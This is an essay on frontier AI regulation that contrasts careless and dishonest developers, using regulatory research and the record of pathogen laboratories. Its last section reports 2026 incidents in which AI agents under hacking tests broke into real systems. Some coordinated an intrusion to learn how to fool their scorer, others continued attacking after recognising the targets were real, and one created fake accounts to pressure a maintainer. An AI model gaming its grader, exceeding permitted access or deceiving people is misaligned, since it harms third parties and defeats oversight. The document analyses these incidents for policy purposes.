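# Designing frontier AI rules around the least competent developer rather than the malicious one

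## Careless developers, defecting developers and malicious outsiders

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, standards and voluntary commitments that governs how companies build and release the most capable AI models. In an early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wanted developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it and keep monitoring it once people were using it. Rules like these have to work both on developers who try to comply and fail and on developers who only pretend to comply. Rule-makers will write different rules depending on which group worries them more.

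A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anderljung and colleagues' definition adds that the model "could" have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, or evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. They suggested identifying such models, as a first, rough method, by *training computation*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed while the model learns, which a developer can estimate in advance. It is an imperfect proxy, since better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation, but some legislators have since written such numbers into law.

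Suppose a rule requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and three companies each have a model that could talk an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The first company means to comply, but its staff have never run such a test. They ask the model some textbook questions, get vague answers and release it in good faith. The second employs expert testers, who see exactly what the model can do, but its managers leave the result out of their report. The third tests well, trains the model to refuse requests for such help and monitors accounts for people trying to get round the refusals.

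The inept company needs a test protocol and people who can run it. A duty of honesty would not help, because the company has told the truth as far as it knows. The dishonest company already has a good protocol, but an outsider needs to check its results without relying on its word. At the careful company, the rule has achieved its purpose, and safety now depends on whether the refusals and monitoring hold up against users who attack them.

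A *careless developer* is an organisation that builds AI in good faith but lacks the skill, staff, procedures or attention to do it safely. A *defecting developer* knowingly breaks a rule or agreement and hides the breach. It may do this only to release before a competitor, without wishing anyone harm. A *malicious outsider* is a user, thief or state that uses someone else's model to cause harm.

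In writing on AI policy, "malicious actor" usually means an outsider. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, puts malicious actors under misuse, among those who deploy AI systems to cause harm. It lists corporations there too, but as users of AI for harmful ends, not as developers that skip a test and lie about it. A law against "malicious actors" may therefore not cover a dishonest developer.

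*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. An *accident* is harm, or a loss of control over a model, that the developer did not intend. This includes an AI system pursuing goals nobody wanted, which Grey and Segerie treat separately as misalignment. Both terms describe the harm rather than the developer, and a careless or defecting developer can bring about either. The inept company in the example has made misuse easier for a stranger. A company that hides evidence of its model evading control may end up with an accident.

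### Why firms break rules

Regulators of factories and food producers met this problem long before AI. In 1980 the American political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz sorted firms by why they break rules. Black (2001) calls this the best known of many such typologies in *Managing Discretion*, a review of research on how inspectors use their powers. An *amoral calculator* breaks a rule when the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. A *political citizen* is usually inclined to obey but may refuse a rule it finds arbitrary or unreasonable. An *organisationally incompetent* firm wants to obey but fails, because its internal controls are weak or it does not know the law well enough. Black would add the irrational non-complier, which breaks rules to reject the agency's authority, without calculating any gain.

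Each diagnosis implies a different job for the regulator. Calculators need a policeman to detect and punish violations. Political citizens need a politician to adjust rules that do not fit and argue for those that do. Incompetent firms need a consultant to work out why the failure happened, find the weak control and suggest a cost-effective fix.

The careless developer corresponds closely to the incompetent firm. The defecting developer is often a calculator, though it can also be a political citizen that hides its noncompliance. A company that thinks a testing rule is pointless is defecting if it files a false report, but not if it openly refuses to follow the rule, because then it hides nothing. Concealment may matter more to the rule-maker than motive, since a regulator can see an open refusal without investigating.

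Detective work is expensive, and fines do not easily replace it. Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, gives the example of a type of stock-market manipulation that earns $10 million on average and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being detected and proved. To deter a calculating firm, the fine must exceed $1 billion, because one hundredth of it must be more than the $10 million gain. A fine of that size may bankrupt the firm and cost its workers their jobs, so a government will hesitate to impose it. Braithwaite calls this problem the "deterrence trap", a term he takes from the lawyer John Coffee. Braithwaite's solution is to remove the firm's ability to offend, for instance by threatening its licence unless it sells the business. Better detection would also help, since with a one-in-two chance of detection and proof, a fine just above $20 million would be enough.

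Consultancy is cheaper, and Braithwaite counts the polite letter among the most effective enforcement techniques. Regulators can also teach a whole industry at once. Australia replaced its detailed rules for nursing homes with 31 broad standards (the United States had over 500 federal ones) and ran a national course on how to meet them. Managers from more than 90 per cent of the country's homes attended. Care seems to have improved, according to Braithwaite, whose team evaluated the reform. But the simpler standards and the course were introduced together, so it is hard to say how much the course contributed.

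### Two ways of misjudging a firm

Black concludes that sanctioning an incompetent firm as if it were a criminal will alienate it without teaching it how to do better. The firm may then start to hide its mistakes, because reporting them would give the regulator evidence against it. This effect on reporting has been inferred more than measured. The nearest support is in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984), which argues that firms are more likely to share newly discovered problems with an agency that will help solve them than with one that will write a simple rule and enforce it to the letter. Hiding problems would be harmful in AI, where dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and the developer's own staff are likely to notice them first.

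The opposite mistake is to treat a developer that deliberately breaks the rules as one that only needs teaching. Scholz cites interviews with American workplace-safety inspectors, many of whom recalled at least one firm that had won their trust, received more casual inspections and used them as cover for evading the rules. A defecting AI developer would accept lessons in testing, and could then hide the results of its improved tests.

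Scholz set out both mistakes in one table, using the example of a factory that pollutes the air. The table shows the tons of pollution avoided each year and the yearly cost to the firm. He based the top-left and bottom-right outcomes loosely on two Californian cases and made up the rest.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons; firm pays $4 million |
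| **Firm evades** | 50 tons; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons; firm pays $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict whatever the firm does. If both reason this way, they end up in the bottom-right cell, although both would prefer the top-left one, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the top-right cell, a strict agency harasses a firm that was cooperating, and in the bottom-left cell, an evading firm dupes a lenient agency.

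Scholz's solution depends on the firm and the agency dealing with each other many times. The agency responds to evasion with strictness and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Cooperation can then be in the interest of even a firm with no sense of civic duty, provided it cares enough about future dealings. Black describes a related scheme by the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in which an agency starts with persuasion and escalates through warnings and penalties to revoking the firm's licence. The threats have to be believable. Black observes that a small consumer-credit firm could well lose its licence, but hardly anyone would expect the government to revoke British Telecom's.

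The careless developer fits this model poorly because it is in the bottom row without having chosen to be there. A heavier penalty might lead it to hire better testers, but a firm that believes its tests are good has no reason to expect a penalty. Repetition is also a weaker remedy for AI than for factory smoke, where an agency can recover from being fooled once about a scrubber. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, since it would never recover from one. In the worst cases, then, the regulator would have no later chance to punish the cheat. And a developer that expects its next model to decide a commercial race may care little about inspections five years from now.

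### Telling the types apart

In the studies that Black reviews, inspectors typically think that most firms are inclined to comply, and attribute violations to ignorance and incompetence. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible. Braithwaite and Scholz both quote this split, but it is one official's impression.

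There are two reasons to discount the inspectors' view somewhat. Black cites a study of pollution officers that found a "striking coincidence" between their preference for cooperation and their tendency to attribute violations to causes that cooperation could cure. The record also leaves out cheats who were never caught. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of sea fishing, where inspectors reach only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and nobody can establish how many violations they miss.

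Newer research does not settle the matter. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, report on a review of 33 long-term studies of corporate offending. Most of the studies found that offending was common, and a small number of firms appeared to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Those firms could equally be habitual cheats or firms that never learn, and a count of violations cannot distinguish between them.

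Ayres and Braithwaite warned against sorting firms into fixed types, because one division may be calculating while another is dutiful, and a responsible firm may turn calculating a month later. For AI, the important mixed case is the firm that grows careless because it is racing its competitors. Grey and Segerie name competition as a pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. A company's managers might halve the testing period to match a rival's launch date, leaving the testers to do an honest but poor job. The company would look careless, but a consultant would not help, because its staff already know how to test and lack only the time that managers chose to cut. If the managers then certify the testing as complete, knowing that it was not, the company becomes a defecting developer. A firm can also start defecting later, if it finds its own mistake after release and decides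 that admitting it would be too damaging.

Kagan, Scholz and Braithwaite advised inspectors to watch how a firm behaves and switch between the roles of policeman, politician and consultant accordingly, rather than guess the firm's type in advance. This is sensible for an inspector who visits the same plant every year, but a legislator has to write the rule before seeing how most of the firms it covers will behave.

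### The order of decisions

A rule-maker first needs to know which kind of failure causes the harm. Accidents in pathogen laboratories and the record of AI developers offer some evidence. If carelessness causes much of the harm, the rule-maker then needs to estimate how many weaker developers will reach dangerous capability, and how soon, because a rule that suits four expert companies may be useless for forty inexperienced ones. That estimate also bears on whom the rule should cover.

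Once the rule-maker knows which developers the rules cover, it can set a *competence standard*, the minimum staff, procedures and demonstrated skill that an organisation must have before it may do dangerous work. No standard will prevent every error, so the rule-maker must then decide how to get developers to report their mistakes and bear the consequences without giving them a reason to stay silent.

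Protection against developers who cheat comes after this, because an outside checker needs a standard to check against. It requires *verification*, meaning checks by outsiders that work even if the developer lies. How much verification to require depends partly on whether those who break agreements are mostly unable or mostly unwilling to comply, a question also disputed in the case of international treaties. The rule-maker can then ask whether each safeguard would stop a careless developer, a defecting developer or a malicious outsider.

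## What laboratory accidents and biological weapons show about the two kinds of rule

The longest record of careless, dishonest and malicious people handling the same technology comes from work with dangerous pathogens. Scientists have surveyed laboratory infections since the 1940s, and a treaty against biological weapons has been in force since 1975. The rules divide roughly into those against mistakes and those against malice. *Biosafety* means preventing accidental infection and accidental release. *Biosecurity* means preventing theft, misuse and deliberate release. *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, includes threats from both inside and outside the laboratory in its definition of biosecurity. A ventilated cabinet protects a technician from a spill, and a lock on the freezer may prevent the same technician from stealing a vial, but neither does both.

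Biosafety rules are mostly a competence standard. Laboratories work at one of four *biosafety levels*. At level 1, students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 2 adds protective cabinets and limits on who may enter. Level 3, for serious diseases that spread through the air, adds sealed rooms with inward airflow. At level 4, staff handle viruses such as Ebola in suits with their own air supply. Each level has its own training, written procedures and inspections. In 2010 and 2011 the world had 38 level-4 laboratories, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, and probably several thousand at level 3.

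The main rule against deliberate use is the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Whether work is allowed depends largely on its purpose, so a state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a missile. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* points out that the convention has no verification mechanism. Inspectors visit nuclear plants under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but the convention provides for no routine visits that might reveal a state is lying about what a laboratory is for.

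### What the counts include

Most recorded laboratory infections come from mistakes by the people doing the work. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched medical journals, media reports and online collections of incidents for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023). They found 309 infections and eight deaths, and attributed 69 per cent of the infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish. They also found 16 escapes. Their table attributes ten to procedural errors and one to an engineering failure, and gives no cause for the other five. The largest escape came from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where staff had used expired disinfectant. More than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually comes from livestock.

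These totals depend heavily on which infections people chose to write up. Nearly four in five of the infections happened in North America, and a single salmonella outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of them. The search covered only three languages. In a follow-up, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (2025), Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. Three more years can hardly explain a total more than twice as large, so much of the difference probably comes from how the studies searched.

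Countries that ask laboratories directly learn of far more accidents. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in over two decades. Canada makes reporting compulsory, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures reported by laboratories between 2016 and 2022. Not every exposure leads to an infection, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A Belgian survey that promised anonymity allows a closer comparison. It found at least 74 infections over about five years, against three in the public record.

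The Belgian figures come from Manheim and Lewis (2022), *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, which puts accidents and attacks on one list, as the infection surveys could not. Manheim and Lewis collected press stories, earlier reviews and documents that campaigners had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and kept only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Six of the 71 events involve deliberate use or tests on human beings, and several of those six rest on allegations. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, and they regard the list as a low estimate. Both accidents and attacks can go unreported, because technicians may fear blame and weapons programmes hide everything they can.

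Accidents far outnumber deliberate events, but the death tolls are closer. The six deliberate entries account for at least 87 deaths, 82 of them in Rhodesia, whose government appears to have spread anthrax during the war of the late 1970s. The accidents account for about 110 deaths, of which at least 100 followed one leak from a secret Soviet weapons plant and four came from laboratories outside weapons programmes.

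The 1977 influenza entry could overturn this tally. That year, a strain that had circulated around 1950 reappeared and infected millions of people. Human action almost certainly brought it back, but nobody has established whether it came from a vaccine trial, a research laboratory or a weapons programme. Manheim and Lewis give no death toll. If one infection in a thousand was fatal, it killed many more people than the other 70 events combined.

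### Four cases

The epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) ended in July 2003. Within a year the virus had escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, a student was infected while working on West Nile virus in a culture that also contained the SARS virus. In Beijing, two researchers fell ill and passed the disease on, and the mother of one of them died. Blacksell and colleagues record 11 cases and 747 people exposed in Beijing, and attribute all three escapes to procedural error.

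Expensive containment did not prevent these mistakes. Manheim and Lewis list the Taiwanese laboratory at level 4, the Singaporean at level 3 and the Beijing at level 2, although *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* puts Beijing at level 3. These were national research institutes with good reason to keep the virus inside. An inspector who watched people work would have helped them more than one who searched for a hidden purpose.

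In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease reached farms near Pirbright in southern England, where two laboratories were working with the virus. The disease is harmless to most people but ruinous for cattle farmers. One of the laboratories treated its waste water with citric acid, which people at the site knew was insufficient, and then sent it through old pipes to a final disinfection stage. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes, and an independent review concluded that they had very likely leaked, as Manheim and Lewis recount. Officials had the herds at four locations slaughtered, and Britain could not export meat normally for several months. Good microbiologists could have worked at Pirbright for years without learning the state of the drains, which is one reason a competence standard has to cover the organisation as well as the individual scientist.

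The leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 also began with poor maintenance. Workers at a Soviet military plant were processing anthrax for use in missiles, in breach of the convention. Someone removed a filter for cleaning, a message about it did not get through, and spores blew out of the plant. Manheim and Lewis put the death toll at more than a hundred. A simple checklist might have saved those people, but no outside inspector could ask to see one, because officially the plant did no such work. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged a military cause only in 1992.

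Sverdlovsk can therefore be classified as an accident, based on what happened, or as a violation, based on who was responsible. Other programmes were also both secretive and careless. Medical records from the American weapons programme, which closed before the convention existed, list 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, and the public learned of most of them decades later.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed envelopes of anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. Manheim and Lewis state as fact that Ivins was the sender.

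If the FBI was right, the sender would have met almost any competence standard. He had the training, the equipment and an approved reason to handle anthrax. The laboratory itself had not set out to break a rule, so he resembles the thief among malicious outsiders more than a defecting developer. Locks, inventories and a second person in the room might have helped. Manheim and Lewis suggest also training fewer people to grow weapon-grade strains. They think a large defence programme may create more danger than it removes, because no terrorist group without such training has carried out a successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen. But training fewer people would also leave fewer who know how to develop a vaccine.

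### Whether rare attacks outweigh common accidents

Expected harm depends on severity as well as frequency, and attacks vary enormously in severity. A rule-maker who looks only at frequency will concentrate on accidents and may underestimate the harm from attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier estimates that a chemical or biological attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. For every 100 attacks that kill 10 people, there would be about 32 that kill 100 and 10 that kill 1,000. Total deaths in the three groups would be 1,000, about 3,200 and 10,000. If this pattern continues, the worst attacks account for most of the expected deaths, even though none has happened yet.

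This pattern may not continue. Past attacks in such data were small, and many used agents that do not pass from person to person. How many people anthrax kills depends largely on how the attacker spreads it, so we can learn little from it about a contagious virus.

Accidents can also have extreme outcomes. Undark describes how analysts estimate the expected deaths from how often workers get infected, how likely such an infection is to start a pandemic, and how many people the pandemic would kill. Manheim and Lewis quote one estimate that an escaped virus resembling avian flu would have perhaps a 15 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. An accident could have started one in 2004 and 2005, when a private company made kits to check whether laboratories could identify influenza strains. Instead of a harmless strain, the company included the one behind the 1957 pandemic, to which most younger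 people had no immunity. Thousands of laboratories around the world received it, but nobody caught it.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that accidents by honest scientists make up only about 5 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity. It argues that a pathogen that lethal would take deliberate design. It makes an exception for *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which some well-meaning researchers had hoped to create. The post attributes most of the risk to non-state attackers, assuming that AI helps them. It acknowledges that its percentages are based on rough intuition.

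The post's remarks about governments are more useful to a rule-maker. It estimates that more than 80 per cent of the risk from state weapons programmes would come from accidental or unauthorised release, as at Sverdlovsk but on a larger scale. A better safety manual cannot prevent such an accident if nobody outside the programme knows the programme exists, so even a rule-maker who worries only about accidents has a reason to want verification.

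Arguing from frequency is also difficult because every count was made while both kinds of rule existed. Attacks may be rare partly because nearly all states have renounced biological weapons and would be ashamed to be caught with them. Their rarity would then be a reason to keep the ban. Similarly, a low accident rate in biosafety level 4 laboratories would be a poor reason to stop requiring protective suits.

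I think the evidence favors rules aimed at incompetence for the scale of harm that has occurred in open laboratories, because training, maintenance and reporting address most of it. The historical counts can't show which kind of rule would better prevent harm larger than any on record, so that argument depends on who could cause it.

### Weak attackers and strong ones

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared possible attackers with a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). An attacker has to pass *N* separate steps between forming the intention and releasing a pathogen. The chance of passing a step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, from almost nothing for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. Powerful attackers are much rarer than weak ones, and their numbers follow a power law. With *x* for power, one can write such a model as:

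expected events from attackers of power *x* ∝ *x*^(−*a*) × [*s*(*x*)]^*N*

Here *a* sets how quickly attackers become rarer as power rises, and *s*(*x*) is the chance of passing one step. The chances multiply because the steps are independent. For a group of *n* equally powerful attackers, the expected number of events is *n* × *s*^*N*.

Suppose that 10,000 amateurs each have a 10 per cent chance at every step, 100 trained biologists have a 50 per cent chance, and one government programme has a 90 per cent chance. These invented numbers give the following expected events:

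| Steps | 10,000 amateurs | 100 biologists | 1 government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The government is the most likely source of an event that takes ten steps, even though amateurs outnumber it 10,000 to one, but amateurs are the most likely source when the event takes only two. The model's main result is that powerful attackers are the more likely culprits when the chain of steps is long, and that weaker attackers quickly become more likely as it gets shorter.

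The result changes if one step is much harder than the rest. If better tools gave the amateurs a 90 per cent chance of passing each of nine steps, but only a one-in-a-million chance of passing the remaining one, all 10,000 of them together would produce about 0.004 events. One very hard step can protect against a great many people, provided nobody finds a way round it. The model covers only intentional acts, so it leaves out accidents, and it counts events regardless of how many people each would kill.

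Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that an attacker who designs a new organism has to find out whether it will spread in the real world, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only a rich organisation that intends harm could cause a global catastrophe. On this view, governments should spend less effort on controlling access for everyone and more on looking for large secret programmes.

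The 1977 influenza counts against this argument. Nobody had to test whether that strain would spread, because it had already done so decades earlier. Montague would reply that doctors can respond faster to a familiar disease, and many older people were indeed immune in 1977, but the strain still infected millions. The argument is stronger for a threat to human survival than for an ordinary pandemic, which a careless laboratory could start with a stored virus.

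### American rules with both aims

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It began in 1996 with controls on transfers, and Congress extended it to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters. A laboratory must register, accept inspections, write both a biosafety plan and a security plan, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks the background of everyone with access.

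In 2010 the programme covered 10,639 approved workers. From 2004 to 2010 laboratories filed 639 reports of releases, of which 11 involved infections. None of those infections was fatal or spread to anyone else.

Some requirements serve both aims. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage. A good inventory would have prevented that, and it would also reveal a theft, because staff are unlikely to notice that an unrecorded vial is missing. Other requirements help one aim and hinder the other. Secrecy makes theft harder but keeps laboratories from learning from each other's accidents. Many of the incidents that the programme reported to Congress appear in Manheim and Lewis's list with the location "unknown".

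A 2024 American policy on *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed without one, Reason (2025) reported that September.

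The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20. It bans federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Creating mirror organisms is one of the seven. If such an outcome is only a possibility, a new review body must examine the proposal before an agency funds it. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in "countries of concern".

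Several provisions would help an honest but inexpert institution. Researchers must take annual training, and a committee of at least five experts must assess risky proposals. A scientist whose experiment may have come under the rules must stop it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Other provisions guard against lying. Scientists must attest in writing that their work is not covered, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of these statements each year.

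The penalties hardly distinguish between dishonesty and incompetence. An institution can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years for making a deliberately false statement, or for failing to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had planned. Agencies may well be gentler with honest mistakes in practice, but the rules as written give a scientist who realises a week late what an experiment has produced a strong reason to say nothing. Black warned that punishing incompetence as if it were crime has this effect.

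The policy also requires more judgement than its predecessors did. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a list of pathogens, while the new one depends on what an experiment might lead to. That closes the loophole for unlisted pathogens, but an inexperienced laboratory can check a list much more reliably than it can predict an outcome. The requirements will not cover privately funded institutions unless Congress acts. Federally funded institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the 2025 order's suspension continues until the new system is in place.

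### Where the comparison with AI fails

Every new level-4 laboratory needs its own sealed rooms, air filters and trained staff, however many others already exist. Much of what makes an AI model safer, by contrast, is code, data and written procedures. Once a leading developer has built a test for dangerous biological knowledge, a weaker developer can copy it, but still needs someone who can tell whether the test works on its own model. Bringing the least competent developers up to an acceptable standard may therefore cost less in AI than it has in microbiology.

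Models can be copied as easily as safeguards can. Someone who steals a vial must keep the organism alive, grow it and spread it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than most terrorist groups, failed at this with anthrax in the 1990s. Someone who copies a model's trained parameters can run the model as soon as they find the computers for it, and can pass it on to thousands of others. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

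*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes a related distinction between nuclear weapons, which only large states could build even with perfect knowledge, and a flaw in banking software, which one person could exploit. Biology falls between the two, and an AI model that coaches amateurs through laboratory work could move it closer to the software case. A careless developer that released such a model would leave every would-be attacker with fewer steps to complete, and could not take the model back after discovering the mistake.

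## Which failures AI developers have had so far

The most detailed accounts of accidents at frontier AI developers concern events between April and July 2026. All of them involve *agents*, AI models that run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. In three of the four cases below, the agents were being tested on how well they could hack. Developers run these tests to learn which safeguards a model will need. They usually turn off the filters that would stop customers from using the model for hacking, because they learn little about its abilities if it refuses to try. With the filters off, safety during the test depends mostly on the test environment and the people watching it.

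### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

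OpenAI had not asked the AI agents to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any task without solving it as intended, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

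OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July an internal server failed under the load from the agents, and the next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

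Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data were affected. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own test on 20 July. This was nine days after the agents first got into the production servers and 23 days after the June alarm. OpenAI told the public a day later.

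The people who responded to the June alarm knew that agents were using a server as a message board and as a way through the network, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. OpenAI has since promised to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who may stop a run, which suggests that neither was clear before. It had also monitored its models' written reasoning mostly when employees used them for coding, and much less in research.

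OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying this incident. An alarm did go off in June, but the people who received it let the run continue.

OpenAI may also have taught its agents some of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents in one training run increasingly exploited their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it.

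### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar accidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real computer systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest intrusions to April. Nobody noticed them for about three months, but staff began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

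The intrusions began in test environments supplied by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted login credentials, reached several hundred rows of the company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased model broke into another company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the target was unrelated to the test. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

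Anthropic first described this as closer to an operational mistake than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified both kinds of failure. The models had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and may have explained away evidence that their targets were real. Operationally, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, but had overlooked tests run by outside companies. It generally checked only a sample of test records, and only afterwards.

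Speed also contributed, because by the spring Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month to catch up. It found problems in more than a tenth of the exercises, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of these flawed exercises to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tried behaved as badly. So flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to the real intrusions, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed exercises.

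### The flood of packages at RubyGems

RubyGems distributes packages of code written in the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026 it received more than 2,000 packages, some carrying attacks, and it closed new sign-ups for four days to stop the uploads. A member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack". SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* blamed "threat actors", the industry's term for criminal and state hackers.

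Four months later, three outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) cites hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names and similarities to another incident in which OpenAI's agents edited public wikis. The agents at RubyGems had tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers could not tell whether they succeeded. Many of the packages fetched publicly available pages from British councils' websites. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's internal records, so they could not explain why the agents chose this method.

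*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had been involved and called the work benign. RubyGems said that it could not tell who had written the packages. Both statements are consistent with the agents having been given a harmless task and doing harm while carrying it out, which would make this an accident like the other cases.

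OpenAI's long silence is harder to classify. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison (2026), commenting on their findings in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possibilities: either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after Hugging Face had taught it what to look for, or it found the attack and decided to keep quiet. The published evidence fits both. The first would be carelessness and the second concealment, although concealment would make OpenAI a defecting developer only if some rule or agreement had required it to disclose the attack.

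### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Testers can be careless as well. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of several companies' models. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the review that followed, which found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

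AISI (2026) found that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The model spent 34 hours on the attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no sign of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had helped make the behaviour possible.

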